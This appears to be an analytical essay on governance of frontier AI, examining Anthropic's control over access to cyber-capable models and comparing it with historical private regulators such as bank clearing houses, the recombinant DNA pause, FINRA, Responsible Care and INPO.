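In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent third-party body of private and public organizations might, in the medium term, be the "ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Andrew Hall proposed turning Glasswing into a regulator. Instead, Anthropic moved the members into its own program. Outside firms check many of the flaws and the US government helps review the top tier, but Anthropic still runs the program and writes its rules. The planned Standards Authority would not fill this role either, since none of its four reported tasks involves deciding who can use a restricted model.

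There is a good case that the emergency measure ended anyway. Anthropic withheld Mythos for lack of safeguards and released a model of the same class nine weeks later, when it judged that it had them. Partners no longer had to keep their findings secret. The closed list grew from about 50 organizations to about 200, and applications under published criteria then replaced it. This change also weakens Singh's objection that members had a head start, since a small browser maker or security firm can now apply for Mythos. Vetting applicants is similar to the customer checks made by companies that sell dangerous chemicals, which are not generally considered a form of government.

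But general release did not give the public what members had received. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on its generally available models, including Fable 5.1, block most cybersecurity work, so a defender who needs those abilities still has to ask Anthropic. The arrangement has no end date and covers "new models moving forward", so Anthropic can restrict the next one without declaring another emergency. In June, the company had already written that Glasswing had taught it how to respond when models cross important capability thresholds.

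Some of the rules give Anthropic influence over the security market as well as over dangerous uses. Members need separate approval for each product or service they build on the program's models and offer to customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs, so it can decide whether some possible competitors may use its best models. The restriction has a sound safety reason, because a reseller could pass hacking abilities on to unvetted people. An independent body could apply the same restriction without a product of its own to protect.

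Exclusive membership was a stopgap, and Anthropic ended it fairly quickly. But Anthropic's control over who may use the strongest hacking abilities now meets most of the conditions for permanent governance, since it has no planned end or transfer and Anthropic can change the rules alone. The US government's role in reviewing the top tier is the closest thing to a handover. The government also showed in June that it could overrule the company through export controls, but these give a rejected researcher no way to appeal.

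Competition will probably weaken Anthropic's control over any particular model. AISI found that Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only months, and anyone can use them without permission. But by the time Mythos Preview's abilities are freely available, Anthropic will have a stronger model that users must apply for in the same way.

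## What became of private regulators in other industries

Project Glasswing lasted six months in its first form, too short a time to show how private regulation usually ends, but other industries have records going back decades. American banks, biologists, stockbrokers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators all set rules for themselves, in most cases after a crash or an accident frightened the public. The government eventually took over regulation from the banks and the biologists. It supervises the brokers' association, inspects reactors alongside the nuclear operators' institute, and leaves the chemical manufacturers' program to the industry.

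### Banking and biology: the government takes over

The United States had no central bank for most of the nineteenth century. In 1853 New York's banks founded a clearing house, where they could settle their checks with one another once a day. By 1914 more than 200 cities had one. *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed* (Jaremski, 2017) reports that a bank joining a clearing house generally paid a fee, opened its books and certified its capital. Members had to accept inspections and often had to hold larger reserves than state law required.

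The clearing houses became regulators because of panics, in which even a sound bank could run out of cash when its depositors all wanted their money at once. From 1857 the New York Clearing House lent members its own certificates. A member pledged assets such as government bonds, received a certificate and used it to pay other members, which saved its cash for depositors. The other members had to accept the certificate and earned interest while they held it. If the borrower defaulted, the remaining members shared the loss in proportion to their capital, so every member had a reason to care whether its rivals were sound.

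During panics, clearing houses stopped releasing information about individual banks (Gorton and Tallman, *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, 2016), which made it harder for depositors to identify the weakest member. *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985) compares the members during a panic to a single firm that produced deposit insurance.

But the insurance covered only members. Jaremski studied seven states between 1880 and 1910 and found that just 56% of the banks in cities with a clearing house had joined. About 35% of members closed over those thirty years, compared with almost 55% of non-members in the same cities. After allowing for differences in size, risk and local growth, he found that a new clearing house made its members less likely to close and other local banks more likely to. Banks elsewhere deposited money in cities with clearing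 houses, which tied the banks more closely together and let trouble spread. Non-members also kept more of their funds in other banks, in the mistaken belief that the clearing house protected the whole city.

The Panic of 1907 exposed this weakness. New York's trust companies, which took deposits like banks, had stayed out of the clearing house because of its reserve requirements. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from the trust companies, even though examiners found many of them solvent. The clearing house refused to help outsiders, so the banker J. P. Morgan had to organize a rescue with money from the Treasury and private investors.

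Congress first passed a stopgap, the Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908, which let groups of banks issue emergency currency under Treasury supervision and set up a commission to study reform. The act was due to expire in 1914, but the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 extended the emergency powers by a year, which proved useful when war in Europe caused another panic in August 1914. The Federal Reserve then took over emergency lending from the private clearing houses, which had run their own system for half a century. The government replaced that system only after a crisis among companies the system did not cover. Private clearing houses kept the job of settling payments, and the one in New York still does it.

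The biologists handed over regulation much faster. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might create bacteria that carried cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until the dangers were clearer. They could not punish anyone who refused, but researchers appear to have complied.

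The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to take over supervision by setting up an advisory committee and writing guidelines. It called for an international meeting, which about 150 people, mostly scientists, attended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to replace the general pause with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but kept the ban on the most dangerous work. NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

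Institutions that broke the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research could lose their NIH funding. Private companies did not depend on that money, and NIH could only ask them to comply. Competition soon made compliance harder even at universities. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. Congress considered several bills that would have bound industry as well but passed none. NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

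### Stockbrokers under the SEC

Congress set up a private regulator for stockbrokers under a public agency. It founded the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, but thousands of dealers traded outside the stock exchanges and the agency was too small to police them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations to write and enforce their own rules under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Act passed, wanted industry to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Dealers formed only one association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm.

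The law did not at first require dealers to join the NASD, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC broader power to change the association's rules, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers. The system that AI companies now cite as a model took 45 years to reach its present strength.

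SEC supervision eventually corrected a serious failure at NASD but did not prevent it. NASD owned the Nasdaq market and was supposed to police its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed in public price data that these dealers almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. Only after this discovery did the SEC act, finding in 1996 that NASD had neglected its duty. NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulatory arm from the market.

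### Responsible Care and the missing penalty

No government agency oversaw the chemical industry's program. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to Nash, who compared trade associations' environmental codes, associations impose such codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

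Versions of the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, had spread to 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1989. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company that had to reduce its waste, for example, could count a program to save office paper. Each member graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for poor results.

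King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program began. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any time, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

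A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so the researchers gave each of 246 chemicals a weight for toxicity. A facility's total emissions in a year were:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

Here *e* is the number of pounds released and *w* is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. King and Lenox then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. A company improved in relative terms if its facilities' emissions fell relative to this benchmark.

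Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of the program. After controlling for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, and its progress sped up after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the program, so the faster progress came from companies outside it.

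The evidence suggests that Responsible Care produced no measurable benefit in its first seven years, but it is too weak to show that the program made its members worse. When the researchers compared each company with its own record before and after it joined or left, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, though that test relied on the few companies whose membership changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

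A weak code probably attracts companies that want protection from criticism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three related problems: poor performers join to improve their image, members make less effort after joining, and companies that don't join still benefit from the better reputation members create. If nobody checks what members do, the public can't tell which ones are careful.

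The industry later tightened the program. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of members' security, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the change to compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. Outside audits address the study's main criticism, but they do not by themselves prove that members began to pollute less.

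### How nuclear operators police one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has most of the powers that Responsible Care lacked. The industry founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. All 22 companies that operate or are building commercial reactors in the United States belong to it. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

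An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The largest visits have traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other companies' plants. Team members watch people at work, put operating crews through simulated emergencies and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive in person. Between visits, its staff check each plant's data for early signs of decline. Weak plants get more frequent attention and, if necessary, a recovery plan.

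If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then its board of directors. The company may have to appear before INPO's board, which consists of the chief executives of other members. Finally, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

Insurance can raise a nuclear plant's costs for sloppy work before there is any violation or accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear companies, and the results affect what each company pays. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so they cannot avoid this by going uninsured. Owners also share liability for each other's accidents, as clearing house members do for each other's failures. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident's costs exceed the plant's own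 liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute.

INPO keeps its reports confidential because it believes that plant workers would otherwise be less frank. The public therefore cannot see which plants scored badly. But if INPO learns that a company has broken a federal rule, it makes sure that someone tells the NRC, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered one shutdown.

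INPO credits its system with large improvements, and US reactors now run at a median of more than 93% of their capacity. But INPO is describing its own work, the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and owners could earn more by keeping reactors running. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. Rees's study still gives good grounds for thinking that INPO reduced the risk of accidents, but nobody can neatly separate its contribution from the NRC's.

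Regular inspection may matter more than the threat of punishment. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if officials closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps companies that make promises under threat mainly want the threat to go away. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

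### Do private rules reduce support for public ones?

Critics of private coordination expect it to weaken the pressure for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran a series of experiments to test this on three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. They told respondents about companies' voluntary environmental programs, varied how much of the industry took part, and measured how much regulation respondents then wanted.

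Even relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company had joined. An earlier version of the study, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. The result for officials is the most worrying, since they help write the rules and might be expected to recognize how little such programs promise.

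The experiments measured opinions just after people read about a program, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it has ever stopped a law. The chemical industry's history suggests the effect is limited. Basta reports that some people saw Responsible Care as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but in 1990, the year after the US association adopted it, Congress passed new rules on preventing chemical accidents. Vivid memories of Bhopal may have outweighed the industry's promises.

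Self-regulation is more likely to delay public regulation than to prevent it permanently. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of regulators, activists and companies, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A delay of a few years may be acceptable in an industry that changes slowly.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Trigger | Powers | Public backstop | Outcome |
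|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank clearing houses, from 1853 | The cost of settling checks, then repeated panics | Inspections, reserve requirements and emergency loans | No agency supervised them | The Federal Reserve took over emergency lending in 1914 |
| Pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Scientists' own warnings | Only the opinion of other scientists | NIH funding conditions from 1976 | Federal guidelines replaced it within two years |
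| Brokers' association, now FINRA, from 1939 | The crash of 1929 and a scattered market | Rules, fines and expulsion | The SEC can change its rules and penalties | It has lasted, and Congress has strengthened it |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 in the US | Bhopal and public distrust | Self-assessment at first, outside checks later | None for the code itself | It has lasted, with no measurable early benefit |
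| INPO, from 1979 | Three Mile Island | Inspections, ratings, insurance costs and suspension | The NRC can shut a plant | It has lasted alongside the regulator |

The biologists asked a particular public agency to take over regulation, and that agency already had money they needed. The bankers had no plan for a handover, and the government stepped in only after a crisis outside their membership. Neither group gave way just because a public authority had become more capable.

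FINRA and INPO have lasted because public agencies find them useful. Without FINRA, the SEC would need many more staff to inspect every broker, and the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects. Both agencies can act if the private body fails. FINRA and INPO also cover nearly everyone who could cause the harm they are meant to prevent, which neither the clearing houses nor Responsible Care did.

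But a private body can also last because it requires little of its members. Responsible Care was cheap to join and good for a company's image, and it survived its weakest years without difficulty. So how long a private regulator has lasted is poor evidence that it works. Better evidence is whether it penalizes violations and whether one member's failure harms the others financially. Bankers and reactor owners could lose money through a rival's mistakes, but chemical companies mostly shared a bad reputation, which they could also try to repair through advertising.

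Five famous cases cannot firmly establish these conditions, because they differ in too many ways and all are American. Historians also write more about bodies that lasted or ended dramatically than about the many codes that companies signed and forgot. Research on AI has the same problem. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, two industries where they say consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes". Such cases can show how a successful consortium works but not how often consortia succeed.

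The oil industry copied the idea of INPO without the independence that a White House commission thought essential. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the co-chairman of the commission on the disaster said it might recommend a body based on INPO, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The commission later advised the industry to keep any such body separate from its main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the Petroleum Institute.

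### How far AI resembles these industries

AI has even fewer companies at its frontier than INPO has members, which should help because a dozen chief executives can know one another's records and put pressure on a laggard. However, nuclear companies hardly competed when they founded INPO, because most sold electricity as local monopolies at prices that states controlled. A reactor owner lost nothing by teaching another to run its plant more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal to rivals how a company trains its models. The brokers are a closer match because they also compete, and they needed both a supervisor and a strong commercial reason to join their private regulator.

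The speed of change is a bigger difference. INPO's two-year cycle of visits suits machines that run for decades, but AI models' time horizons may grow a hundredfold between visits. Those horizons could grow more than twentyfold even in sixteen months, the time from Asilomar to the NIH guidelines. INPO's system for sharing lessons would transfer better. Members must submit a first record of the most urgent events within six business days, and INPO can turn lessons from serious events into compulsory standards for all members, which the Frontier Model Forum cannot do.

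INPO and the NRC know whom to watch because nobody can run a commercial reactor without a license, but anyone with enough computing equipment can run an open-weight model. AI developers outside the club resemble the trust companies of 1907, except that many are in other countries and some users are anonymous. The banking record suggests that outsiders may also take more risks because they believe the club has made the whole system safe. For example, a business might connect a poorly tested open model to its systems because it has heard that the industry now has safety standards. There is no evidence yet that this is happening, but a standards body could reduce the risk by stating which models it has not checked.

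A private body that every leading developer joined would be the hardest to undercut, but if the Malhotra experiments apply to AI, it would also weaken demand for a law the most. This is a reason to obtain the public backstop before membership is complete.

Outsiders would find it harder to detect failures by a private AI regulator. King and Lenox relied on emissions data that the law required every large factory to report in the same form, and the economists who exposed the Nasdaq dealers relied on published prices. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no common series of incidents or test results that would let a researcher compare members of a private scheme with non-members. Regular public inspection of all developers would help supply that data, and Short and Toffel's findings suggest that it would also make companies more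 likely to keep their promises.

Finally, AI has not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI's rivals did not suffer for it. Only the biologists organized themselves before a disaster. They had a single public funder that could turn their agreement into a rule, whereas frontier developers get most of their money from private investors and customers.

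Shared insurance might give AI companies a financial stake in one another's safety before an accident happens. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that the law require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer like the one that reads INPO's reports. Such an insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more. But it would have to price disasters that have never happened, and premiums set too low would make the arrangement look safer than it was. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer on their own, so this form of private regulation would need a law from the start. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research.
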